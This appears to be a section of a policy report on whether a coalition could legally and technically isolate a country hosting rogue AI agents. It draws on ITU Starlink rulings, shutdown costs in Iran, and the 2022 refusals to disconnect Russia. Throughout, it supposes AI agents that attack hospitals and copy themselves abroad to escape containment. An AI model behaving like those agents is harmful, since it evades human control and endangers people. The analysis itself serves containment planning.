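No state has a general right to satellite internet from a foreign company, so SpaceX could stop serving the haven state without breaking international law. Iran has spent more than three years trying to establish that a state can also force a foreign operator to switch off its service. It complained to the Radio Regulations Board, a 12-member ITU body that interprets the rules on radio frequencies.

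Under the ITU's rules, satellite terminals shouldn't transmit from a country that hasn't authorized them. A government that finds such terminals has to try to stop them itself. If it can't, the state that registered the satellite system with the ITU has to cooperate as far as possible to resolve the matter. For Starlink, that state was Norway, with the United States listed as an associated administration.

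The Board first considered the complaint in March 2023. De Selding reports in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* that the Board asked the United States and Norway that October to take immediate action. Neither acted to Iran's satisfaction. Norway argued that the rules did not explicitly require it to impose the Board's decisions on the operator.

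The Radio Regulations Board (2025) rejected that argument in its decisions of November 14, 2025. It noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area, which proved that the company could locate terminals and switch them off remotely. The Board also held that Iran didn't have to find every terminal before Norway had to help, because such a requirement would make the rule impossible to use. It did ask Iran to keep looking, since Iran had not described its own efforts. The Board asked Norway to comply with the rules and "strongly urge[d]" it to have Starlink disable the terminals immediately. It also ordered that a web page about the case be published.

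Starlink kept operating, including during the January blackout. Madory notes that the Board has no direct power to enforce its decisions.

By the Board's next meeting, in March 2026, Iran was claiming that Starlink had assisted "terrorist operations" and asking the Board to suspend the system's frequency registrations. Ms. Beaumier, a Board member, replied that nothing in the regulations gave the Board that power (ITU, 2026). The United States argued that the Board had already exceeded its authority by reading into the rules a duty that governments had deliberately left out. Several members rejected this. By then, some American frequency registrations also supported the service, so one member suggested calling on both Norway and the United States to comply. An ITU official said that an explicit request to help locate the terminals might be futile in the current political situation.

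The dispute supports a state's claim to decide which satellite services operate on its territory, but this would help the haven state more than the coalition. If the haven state licensed a Chinese operator to serve its data centers, the service would be authorized and the coalition would have no grounds for complaint. The rule would help a government that had lost control of part of its territory and wanted to stop the agents there from using smuggled terminals, but the government would still need the operator or the operator's home state to cooperate.

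Jamming is legally riskier than refusing service. The ITU's constitution forbids members to cause harmful interference to each other's radio services. The ITU official told the Board that Iran's jamming of Starlink reception within its own territory was, strictly speaking, not prohibited by international law. A coalition that jammed signals inside the haven state from an aircraft or ship couldn't make the same argument, because it would be jamming outside its own territory, and its signal might also reach a third country.

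The Board's other cases suggest that little would happen to a coalition that did it anyway. In November 2025, the Board again strongly urged Russia to stop interfering with other countries' satellites, after Russian military installations had affected French and Swedish ones. It rejected the idea that military transmitters were outside its remit. The interference with Swedish satellites was continuing. Israel was more cooperative after its interference with satellite navigation affected Egypt and Jordan. It promised to transmit only against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, for at most 15 minutes at a time, and the Board had received no complaints since. Rules like these would suit a coalition that wanted to jam a brief burst of traffic, but they wouldn't permit months of jamming.

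### Human rights

The haven state's residents keep their rights whatever their government has done. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom only by law and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim such as national security or protecting other people's rights. A restriction is necessary only if a milder measure wouldn't work, and it must also be proportionate, meaning that its harm doesn't outweigh its benefit.

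UN bodies have applied these tests to shutdowns many times. In 2011, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts declared that cutting off internet access for whole populations can never be justified, even on national security grounds. In 2016, the Human Rights Council condemned measures that deliberately disrupt access to information online in violation of human rights law. The UN human rights office reported in 2022 that shutdowns very rarely meet the tests of necessity and proportionality, because they affect everyone and block emergency calls along with everything else. Those reasons also apply to isolating a country.

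These statements concern governments disconnecting people at home. The covenant less clearly protects people abroad from a coalition, because it obliges each state to respect the rights of people in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Residents of the haven state are neither in the coalition's territory nor under its control in the usual sense, but the filters would be in its territory. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain was responsible for intercepting the communications of two people who lived abroad, because the interception took place in Britain. A court could apply the same reasoning to blocking. The coalition's own residents could also sue, since they would lose contact with relatives, customers and news sources in the haven state.

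A Security Council order wouldn't necessarily end such lawsuits. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's highest court annulled EU measures enforcing UN sanctions against a man because he had had no chance to challenge them.

Courts would probably accept that protecting hospitals from AI agents is a legitimate aim. The coalition would find it harder to show that the measure is necessary, because that depends on whether isolation would work. If Dune kept carrying the agents' traffic, or complete copies had already spread abroad, isolation would bring little benefit to weigh against the harm to millions of people. The coalition's case would be stronger if it acted early, had already asked the government to shut down the data center, and could explain why blocking only that data center's addresses would fail. It would also help to exempt emergency and medical services, set an end date and let an independent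 body review the evidence at each renewal.

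## What would isolation cost, and who would pay?

Isolation would hurt the haven state's residents most, and few of them would have any say over the agents or the government that tolerates the agents. It would also hurt neighboring countries and the coalition's own citizens. The best recent evidence of what residents lose comes from Iran, whose government cut the country off from the global internet twice in 2026.

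### What Iranians lost

Two figures recur in accounts of the January cut, and both are less reliable than they look. The Wikipedia article *2026 Internet blackout in Iran* (2026) reports that the shutdown cost $35.7 million a day, according to the communications minister, and that online sales fell by 80%.

On January 26, the minister, Sattar Hashemi, said that the core of the digital economy was losing 500 billion tomans a day, and that the total with side effects was 5 trillion. According to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), this was an initial estimate by one of his deputies, and it is unclear how the ministry calculated it. Journalists and ASL19 converted the 5 trillion into dollars at different exchange rates, so the following five figures are all the same estimate. The $35.7 million comes from an IranWire article of January 28 and implies a rate of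 about 140,000 tomans to the dollar. CE Report's *Iran's economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* gives $34.5 million, and Baghishov (2026), in *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts*, gives about $50 million. ASL19 gets about $38 million at the central bank's rate and about $32 million at the free-market rate.

The 80% figure comes from Reza Olfatnasab, who heads a union of online businesses. On January 28, he said that many of them had seen sales fall "by up to 80%", which describes badly hit firms, not all online sales. Iran International's headline, *Iran online sales fall 80% during internet shutdown, union head says* (2026), dropped the "up to", and the Wikipedia article followed the headline.

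The Tehran Chamber of Commerce estimates that at least 500,000 shops sell through Instagram and support about a million jobs. *No clicks, no revenue* (Abedi, 2026) describes a clothing seller in Tehran who laid off all her workers after a week, closed her workshop and sold her sewing machines. Hashemi said that the average online business could survive 20 days. Women lost a lot of this work, because many of them ran small online businesses from home. In April, a vice president said that women had filed about a third of the unemployment insurance claims of the previous 40 days, according to *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout*. The war was also destroying jobs, so the shutdown doesn't explain all of those claims.

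Electronic payments in Iran fell less than some reports suggest. Shaparak, which oversees them, recorded 12.66 billion transactions over the winter, against an expected 13.4 billion, according to Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026). Even if the whole shortfall of less than 6% fell within the winter's 41 days of shutdown, transactions on those days were only about an eighth below normal. bne IntelliNews, citing internal data, reported that payment volumes fell by 50% to 90%. Card payments inside Iran can run on the domestic network, which mostly worked during the second cut. In a haven state whose banks kept their systems on foreign cloud servers, people might not be able to buy groceries with a card.

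Harm to patients is harder to count. Access Now, a digital-rights group, warned in March that shutdowns in conflict zones block access to food and medicine (Global Voices, *Reporting when the internet goes dark*, 2026). A shutdown can also stop hospitals from reaching their doctors in an emergency, according to a UN article republished by allAfrica. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet in the autumn of 2025, the blackout disrupted emergency communications after an earthquake, grounded flights and interrupted banking (Schneier on Security, *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon*, 2025).

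Isolation need not stop domestic phone calls, so hospitals could still call in surgeons. Any hospital that kept its patient records on a foreign server would lose access to them at once. Other harm would probably build up over weeks as pharmacies ran short of drugs that importers could no longer order or pay for. Outsiders might learn little of this at the time. According to Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026), Iran's blackout made it almost impossible for humanitarian organizations to assess conditions on the ground.

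### Cuts that lasted for years

Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 95.4% of the internet shutdowns in its data ended within 30 days. An isolation could last much longer, because the coalition would have to keep it up until somebody dealt with the agents.

Rosson and Anthonio (2026) warn in *Deliberately forgotten*, a report for Access Now, that indefinite shutdowns are becoming more common. In anonymous testimony from places including Myanmar, Sudan, Gaza and Annobón, an island of Equatorial Guinea, people described losing touch with relatives and struggling to get information or earn a living. Access Now argues that people often still lack a usable connection after a shutdown is officially over, since equipment may be damaged and service may come and go (CircleID, *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across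 Conflict Regions*). The Ethiopian region of Tigray was cut off for about 819 days during the country's civil war, and new restrictions have since raised fears that it will be isolated again.

Of the long internet shutdowns, the one in Al Hudaydah, Yemen, most resembled the isolation of a country. In September 2020, Houthi forces sabotaged fiber-optic cables to cut off districts their opponents held. The outage lasted 523 days, continuing long after the fighting that prompted it.

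Some losses continue after service returns. Felicia Anthonio of Access Now says in TechRadar's *The Sound of the Silenced* that shutdowns forced most of the young technologists in Cameroon's English-speaking regions to leave the country. A haven state could likewise lose the engineers it would need to find the agents and shut them down.

### How to estimate the loss

The simplest method starts with the part of the economy that depends on the internet. If $Y$ is the country's annual GDP, $s$ is the share of it that depends on the internet, and $f$ is the fraction of that activity that the cut stops, the direct daily loss is

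$$L = \frac{Y \times s \times f}{365}$$

If the haven state has a GDP of $100 billion and 6% of it depends on the internet, a cut that stops all of this activity would cost $6 billion divided by 365, or about $16 million a day. Over 88 days, the length of Iran's second cut, that comes to about $1.4 billion.

These figures leave out knock-on losses, such as a factory's lost sales when its customers can no longer place orders. If the knock-on losses equal the direct ones, the cost doubles to about $33 million a day. But if only 4% of GDP depends on the internet and a domestic network keeps half of that activity going, the direct cost is about $5.5 million a day. So plausible assumptions about the same country produce estimates that differ by a factor of six.

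ASL19 used this method for Iran and estimated a loss of about $40 million a day, based on a GDP of $371.2 billion and a digital share of 4%. Other estimates, cited by Iran International, put the digital share at 5% to 6%, and at 6% the same formula gives $61 million a day. ASL19 notes that its result is close to the minister's figure, but his figure included side effects and ASL19's did not, so the match is weaker support than it seems. ASL19 also assumed that the digital economy stopped completely, though ride-hailing and delivery apps kept running during the second cut.

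The table compares estimates of the daily loss. The lowest, from Ehsan Chitsaz, a deputy communications minister, appears in National Herald's *Internet shutdown squeezes Iran's ailing businesses amid protests, currency slide*.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Millions of dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ehsan Chitsaz, deputy minister (National Herald) | Cost to Iran | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Sattar Hashemi, minister (CE Report) | Core of the digital economy | 3.5 |
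| Ali Hekimjavadi, head of an IT professional body (CE Report) | Direct losses | 20.6 |
| NetBlocks (National Herald) | Cost to Iran, from World Bank and other indicators | More than 37 |
| Afshin Kolahi, Iran's Chamber of Commerce (ASL19) | Direct losses | 30 to 40 |
| Afshin Kolahi (ASL19) | Direct and indirect losses | 70 to 80 |

The people making these estimates also had something at stake. Businesses wanted their connections back, and the communications ministry was arguing with officials who had ordered the cut. The hardline newspaper *Kayhan* accused the ministry of using "fabricated figures". Abedi reports that Iran has no standard way of measuring its digital economy, so nobody could settle the argument over the figures.

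Another method is to estimate statistically how past shutdowns affected GDP. The Internet Society released a tool for this, the NetLoss Calculator, in 2023. It announced in *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (June 2026) that it was removing the tool from its site's main menu and would no longer show its results automatically on country pages, because such estimates need to be as accurate as possible. A coalition that had to prove in court that its measures were proportionate should therefore present a range of costs and explain the assumptions behind it.

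### Cover for the government

Governments often cut off the internet to hide violence. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian forces killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders between December 31 and January 3, before the national cut. Amnesty was then investigating reports that the forces had carried out more unlawful killings once the country was offline. Estimates of the final death toll range from an official count of 3,117, which includes members of the security forces, to reports of up to 30,000 mentioned by Global Voices. HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency, counted 5,858. Mehdi Mahmoudian, an activist in Iran who documents abuses, said that losing the internet had prevented him from verifying information or sharing testimony.

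This doesn't prove that the cut caused more killing, because governments tend to impose shutdowns when they are already planning to use force. In an isolation, the coalition would choose the timing, and the haven state's government might have no crackdown planned. But if protests broke out over the shortages, its police could attack the protesters with much less risk of being seen abroad.

The government could also gain more control over what its people hear. Prakash (2026), in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*, argues that moving people onto domestic platforms makes them easier to monitor. Residents of an isolated country would have to use such platforms, whether or not their government had planned it. They would also have foreigners to blame for the cutoff. Rudaw reports that when Kolahi published his estimates, some Iranians online accused him of helping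 the enemy by calling for the internet to be restored, even though their own government had shut it down. That accusation would be far more dangerous to a critic in a country that foreigners had cut off.

### Would pressure make the government cooperate?

The argument for pressure is that a government can't ignore losses like these forever. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* argues that each shutdown does serious economic and political harm to Iran's rulers. Six weeks into the 2022 protests, the head of the mobile operator RighTel complained in an open letter that the digital crackdown was crippling his business. Dara Conduit, a lecturer at the university, has warned that blanket shutdowns may widen the opposition. Iran's government restored access in May 2026, while its vice president was saying that the cuts had hurt the economy.

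But this took 88 days. ASL19 estimates that the direct loss by then was about $3.6 billion, or 1% of a year's GDP. Copies of the agents could spread abroad in days, so economic pressure would come far too late to contain them. It might eventually persuade a government to shut down the ones still running on its territory, but by that time many small businesses would have closed, since the average one in Iran could last only 20 days.

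Iran could also end its losses by reversing its own order, but a haven state would have to give in publicly to foreign demands, which is harder for any government. Pressure would be most likely to work if the coalition asked for something specific, such as letting inspectors into one data center, and promised to restore service the same day. A government that had lost control of the territory where the agents ran couldn't comply, so pressuring it would be pointless.

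### What neighbors and the coalition would pay

Some neighbors send their own traffic through the haven state, as Central Asian countries do through Russia. If a neighbor has a GDP of $20 billion, 6% of which depends on the internet, and the isolation stops a quarter of that activity, the direct loss is about $800,000 a day. A group of rich countries could easily reimburse that, but paying for other routes before the cut would be better, because reimbursement doesn't keep a hospital online. The coalition would also benefit from being generous, since a neighbor with unreimbursed losses would be more tempted to sell the haven state a replacement link.

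Foreign companies would lose contact with their branches, suppliers and customers in the isolated country. Iran is a poor guide to the size of this loss, because sanctions had already driven most Western companies out. A country that writes software or runs call centers for coalition businesses would cost much more to isolate. Families would suffer too. After the February 28 cut, Iranians abroad reported that they couldn't reach relatives at home.

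The coalition would also lose sources of information when it needed to know which building housed the agents, whether the police had been there and whether officials were lying. Diplomats could keep talking over their embassies' satellite links. But a data-center technician who had been passing information abroad through an ordinary messaging app would lose the app, and a smuggled satellite terminal could get the technician arrested. Isolation might provide a little information by revealing which social media accounts were run from the country. When Iran went offline in January, many accounts on X that supported Scottish independence went silent, which helped researchers connect them to Iran.

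The haven state could retaliate. It could have a fishing boat drag its anchor across a coalition member's cable, then call the break an accident. If cables between other countries crossed its territory, as they cross Egypt's, it could switch them off. It could also seize foreign companies' offices or arrest their staff. Isolation wouldn't necessarily stop its hackers, since they could work from abroad. During Iran's January blackout, the Iran-linked group Handala reportedly routed attacks through Starlink. An island state with one cable would risk far more by joining the coalition than Germany would.

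The most serious risk is that the haven state's military might mistake the cut for the start of an attack. Britain cut Germany's cables within a day of declaring war, and a military whose country suddenly lost its foreign connections could reasonably suspect that an attack was coming. It might disperse its missiles or call up reserves, and the coalition's armed forces might then respond. Against a nuclear-armed state, this risk alone could outweigh the benefit of containing the agents.

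A coalition could make a misunderstanding less likely by announcing the cut, saying what would end it, keeping military and diplomatic hotlines open, and avoiding troop movements. Changing router settings would look less like an attack than sending warships to cut cables. Announcing the cut days in advance would give the agents time to copy themselves abroad, so the coalition would probably have to notify the government at the moment of the cut and rely on hotlines it had already tested.

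### Exemptions for hospitals and aid

Exemptions could prevent some of the worst harm, although the AI agents might escape through them. Governments that order shutdowns already make exceptions. Uganda left some critical services running during its nationwide cut in January 2026, according to Pulse Ghana's *15 African countries that have restricted the internet or social media*. In April, Iran's Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of its commercial cards would be able to register for the "Pro Internet" service, and ASL19 then saw approved traffic slowly increase.

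Governments under sanctions can exploit exemptions meant to protect civilians. The UN's oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine from 1996 to 2003. The UN reported that the average daily ration rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 calories. But Saddam Hussein's government chose the contractors, and a UN inquiry concluded in 2005 that it had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks. If a coalition let the haven state's government decide which hospitals and companies got a connection, that government could sell access or reserve it for supporters.

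The other problem is that companies may not use the exemption. American sanctions on Iran allow sales of medicine, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks and drug companies were refusing lawful business because they feared penalties. Similarly, a transit provider would find it simpler and safer to drop all of the haven state's traffic than to maintain a list of approved hospitals and risk punishment for a mistake. The coalition would do better to pay one provider to carry the exempted traffic and promise not to prosecute it for honest errors.

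Aid organizations would also need a standing exemption, so that they wouldn't have to apply case by case. In December 2022, the Security Council adopted one for humanitarian work affected by its asset freezes. A coalition could approve the UN's aid agencies and the Red Cross in advance and let them run their own satellite terminals at hospitals. The haven state would still have to give permission, and its government might refuse so that it could use footage of dark hospital wards as propaganda.

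## Would imposed disconnection split the global internet?

Isolation could also harm people far from the haven state. The internet works as one network because operators everywhere rely on the same list of domain endings and the same address registries, and browsers trust mostly the same security certificates. Governments that feared losing access to these might build their own. Ukraine nearly tested this in 2022, when it asked the organizations that run these systems to disconnect Russia.

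### Ukraine's request and the refusals

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister wrote to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names. Fedorov (2022) asked it to revoke Russia's country endings (.ru, .рф and .su), help revoke the certificates of websites under them, and shut down the root servers in Saint Petersburg and Moscow. These certificates let a browser check that it has reached the real site, and they are separate from the ones that protect routing. Fedorov said he would also ask RIPE NCC, the address registry that covers Russia, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. He argued that Russian propaganda sites had made the invasion possible and that Russian attacks were stopping Ukrainians from communicating.

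On March 2, 2022, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off. Its chief executive, Marby (2022), called it an independent technical organization with no authority to impose sanctions "regardless of the provocations", according to the passages quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. For country domains such as .ru, ICANN mainly checks requests that come from within the country concerned, and its policies don't let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Marby warned that acting on another country's request would permanently damage trust in the system. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* adds that he also objected on practical grounds, because independent operators run the root servers and other organizations issue the security certificates.

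On March 10, RIPE NCC refused to withdraw the addresses. In *RE* (2022), its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, wrote that the registry had no mandate to do so because it is bound by Dutch law and by policies its community develops. He also argued that withdrawing them would probably have no immediate effect on Russian traffic but could damage the coordination that keeps the internet stable.

Network operators use the registry to find out where traffic comes from, so Holen argued that deleting Russia's records would have made it harder for them to decide what to block. A coalition hunting for rogue AI agents would have the same problem if it got a haven state's records deleted, because it would need those records to write its filters.

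Both organizations helped Ukraine in other ways. RIPE NCC promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if they couldn't pay their invoices. ICANN's board set aside an initial $1 million for emergency internet access, according to a letter from its chair, Botterman (2022).

The registry was already less independent of governments than Holen's letter might suggest. *Sanctions and the Internet*, a report by Badiei that RIPE NCC funded, records that in 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry classed internet addresses as economic resources under EU sanctions law. RIPE NCC therefore has to freeze the addresses of any sanctioned member. A freeze stops the holder from transferring addresses or getting more, but leaves the registration in place, so the network stays online. To make a registry do more, a government would need a new law or a court order, and the Netherlands could in principle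 provide one.

### The case against disconnecting Russia

*Internet Impact Brief* (Campbell and Gahnberg, 2022), written for the Internet Society, examined what carrying out Ukraine's requests would do. It found that shutting down the root servers in Russia would achieve almost nothing. Those servers are local copies, so lookups would go to copies abroad and take slightly longer, and any operator can run its own copy.

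They expected the other requests to do more damage. If browsers stopped accepting the certificates of Russian sites, many users would learn to click through the warnings and so become easier to deceive with fake sites. Withdrawing the addresses could leave two unrelated networks using the same ones, and no protocol exists for running the internet that way. The worst effect might be on other governments. Campbell and Gahnberg argue that even if the measures could be reversed, the precedent would remain, and governments that wanted to control access could cite it.

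The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called the request an invitation to "institutional suicide". Governments and companies had created ICANN to keep technical coordination out of disputes between states, and the group argued that ICANN would lose that independence by taking orders from one side. The group also thought the request was unnecessary because Ukrainian networks could block Russian addresses themselves. If anything, it preferred to ask whether ICANN's community could write a policy for transferring .ru to a new operator, but it doubted that other countries' domain operators would accept a rule that might be used against them.

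The Internet Governance Project also argued that isolation would help the Russian government by cutting its citizens off from independent news. Access Now's *Civil society letter to Biden Admin re Russia sanctions and internet access* (2022) warned that it would hurt Russians who were organizing against the war or looking for information about it. These arguments carry less weight when the target is AI agents, because a coalition isolating a haven state would be trying to stop network traffic, and public opinion there would matter mainly if residents could push their government to act. The arguments about addresses, certificates and precedent apply whatever the reason for the cut.

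### A shared list of networks to block

On the day RIPE NCC replied, another group published *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (2022), a proposal for narrower sanctions. Bill Woodcock, who heads Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet exchange points, signed it with a few dozen others, including a director of ICANN, a RIPE NCC board member, three members of the European Parliament and Doug Madory of Kentik.

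The signatories agreed that disconnecting a whole population is disproportionate. They proposed that a small committee of the internet community publish a list of sanctioned addresses and domain names, starting with the Russian military and its propaganda outlets. Networks could subscribe to the list, and their routers would apply it automatically. Operators already block spammers this way, so they would need no new technology. In *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Woodcock (2022) expected the list to be empty 99% of the time.

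The statement also compared the list with other measures. The table combines the statement's judgments with Campbell and Gahnberg's and adds the likely effect on an agent in a haven state.

| Measure | Effect on the agent | Risk to the shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the country's ending from the root | Almost none, since foreign names still work | The country sets up its own root, and others may follow |
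| Revoking website certificates | Almost none | Residents become easier to defraud, and the state issues replacements |
| Withdrawing addresses from the registry | Little at first | Two networks may use the same addresses |
| Altering routing-security records | Loses contact through networks that check them | Networks stop checking, so false routes spread more easily |
| Shared list of networks to block | Loses contact with networks that subscribe | Small, since names and addresses stay the same |

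Campbell and Gahnberg opposed sanctions through the internet's governing bodies, while the signatories wanted a limited form of them. Yet both expected that tampering with routing-security records would lead some operators to stop checking routes against them. The signatories considered tampering the most effective of the registry measures but rejected it as an unacceptable risk. Their agreement is a good reason for a coalition to leave those records alone, even though changing them might cut off a haven state within hours.

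Network operators criticized the list as soon as Woodcock announced it. Randy Bush, a veteran engineer, asked who would be next, and Woodcock replied that a list limited to military and propaganda networks didn't worry him much. Brandon (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, pointed out that nobody could realistically carry out such disconnections at the time, so a framework for them could only lead to more of them. On another mailing list, Knodel (2022), in *Censorship*, complained that the proposal ignored its likely effects in more important political forums.

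The idea survived in a different form. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Sanctions Impact Internet Operators* reports that Woodcock described it at the DEF CON security conference that August as the Internet Sanctions Project, whose purpose was to turn sanctions that governments had already imposed into lists that network equipment can read. Under the original plan, five months earlier, the internet community would have judged for itself which networks deserved blocking. Now governments were choosing the targets, and the project was helping companies obey them. This version is probably easier to run, because companies have a legal reason to subscribe. It also means the list could grow as fast as sanctions do.

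Operators could still choose whether to subscribe to a shared list wherever no law required it. Even where a law applies, results vary. The EU's 2022 ban on RT and Sputnik bound every member state, but governments left the blocking to individual providers, and many of the sites stayed partly reachable. In a haven case, a shared list could save a coalition weeks of sending filters to thousands of operators, but it would have no effect on a transit provider like Dune, which would not subscribe.

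### How a split could happen

The easiest way for a haven state to prepare for being cut off by a coalition is to copy the root of the domain name system and tell the country's internet providers to use the copy. Nobody notices at first, because the copy is identical to the original. If ICANN later deletes the country's domain, say .xx, the copy still contains it, and residents can still open local sites.

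Next, the state creates its own authority for website certificates and has residents install it on their phones and computers. Foreign companies can then no longer disable the country's banking sites by revoking their certificates. But the government can also issue a false certificate for a foreign email service and use it to read its citizens' messages.

Routes and cables cost more to replace. The haven state needs domestic links between its networks, equipment from suppliers outside the coalition, and cables to countries that won't join the coalition. Those countries have a reason to cooperate because their companies trade with the haven state. If a neighbor's customers can no longer open .xx sites, its providers may switch to the haven state's copy of the root. Other governments that fear sanctions might then adopt that copy too.

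Two DNS roots can coexist as long as their records match. They would conflict if, for example, ICANN gave .xx to a government in exile while the alternative root left it with the old government. The same web address would then lead to different sites depending on the user's provider. IP addresses could conflict in the same way if the group set up its own registry and assigned blocks that RIPE NCC had given to someone else.

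Once that happened, later cuts would achieve less, because more of the haven state's economy would keep running without the rest of the internet. The coalition would also lose leverage over other members of the group, because they would already have somewhere else to connect. Attacks would become harder to trace, since investigators rely on shared records to find out who holds an address.

Something similar happened with payments. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks, and Russia built a domestic system for processing card payments. When both companies suspended their Russian business in March 2022, cards that Russians already held kept working inside the country.

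### What Russia has built

The clearest internet example also comes from Russia. In 2022, some foreign companies revoked or stopped renewing certificates for sanctioned Russian banks. That March, the digital ministry began issuing certificates from its own authority, and the country's largest bank, Sberbank, started moving its sites to them later that year. The main foreign browsers don't trust the authority, so customers have to use a Russian browser or install the authority's certificate themselves. A foreign withdrawal directly caused this first part of the mechanism.

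Other preparations began earlier. The explanatory note to Russia's 2019 sovereign internet law cited the American cyber strategy of September 2018 as a threat, so fear of a foreign cutoff was at least the official reason. The government then used the law's filtering boxes mostly to censor foreign services at home, which suggests it might have wanted them anyway. Iran also said its domestic network would protect it from being cut off, but has relied on it mainly during shutdowns it imposed itself.

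There is less evidence that other countries are joining. In 2017, Russia's Security Council told ministries to discuss a separate root system with Brazil, India, China and South Africa, but the countries are not publicly known to have built one. Russia also had not left the global routing system. It still depended heavily on foreign carriers a year after the invasion, according to data from Huffaker and colleagues.

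Russia has replaced some of what foreigners could withdraw and kept its connections to the rest. But ICANN and RIPE NCC refused Ukraine's request, and most governments tried to keep Russians online. Badiei points to an EU regulation of June 2022 that exempted electronic communications between Russia and the EU from part of the sanctions. The Russian case therefore can't show how a country would behave if outsiders really tried to disconnect it. Fear of disconnection was enough to start Russia's preparations, so an actual disconnection would presumably speed them up, in Russia and elsewhere. British control of cables had a similar effect on the United States after the First World War.

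### How much would one isolation change?

People who favor isolation can reply that governments already divide the internet. China filters its border traffic, and Iran cut off most of its population for 88 days, so one cut imposed by a coalition might add little. Andrew Sullivan, then head of the Internet Society, thought both self-imposed and externally imposed disconnection were wrong for the same reason, according to Domain Incite. Still, the Iranian case suggests that a long disconnection does not by itself create a second internet. Traffic began returning within hours of the government lifting the cut in May 2026, because Iran's networks had kept the same addresses and the rest of the world still recognized them.

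The method therefore matters at least as much as the length of the cut. If a coalition only ends transit and filters routes, it can reverse both steps, and the haven state's networks can rejoin the same system. Deleting domain endings or reassigning addresses gives the haven state a reason to replace that system.

Supporters could also limit the precedent, as Woodcock tried to do, by reserving isolation for one rare situation. A rule might apply only when agents in a country are attacking people abroad and its government refuses to stop them. But governments would decide when the rule had been met. China could accuse Taiwan of sheltering rogue agents and ask friendly carriers to disconnect it, and outsiders might find it hard to prove who controlled the agents. Companies also tend to go further than the rules require. Badiei reports that Pakistan's main fixed-line operator had built cables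 to connect with Iran by 2017 but never used them, because its equipment supplier would not let its products be used for business with Iran.

A third reply is that rogue AI threatens every government, so isolation might win support that Ukraine could not. Wide support alone would not have been enough, since Campbell and Gahnberg note that ICANN and RIPE NCC refused Ukraine even though some 141 countries had backed a UN call for Russia to withdraw its troops. But RIPE NCC said that it follows policies made by its community, and Woodcock's group thought that community could in principle adopt one that withdrew addresses. Russian and Iranian networks belong to the community. They might support a rule against agents that were also stealing from their own banks, but probably not if they expected Western governments to use it against them.

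Governments would have to agree on such a policy before an emergency, because negotiating it would take months and copies of the agents could spread abroad within days. Broad agreement would reduce the risk of a split, since governments that had helped write the policy would have less reason to fear it. Those left out would have a strong reason to prepare an alternative system, which could have more than a billion users from the start if China were among them.
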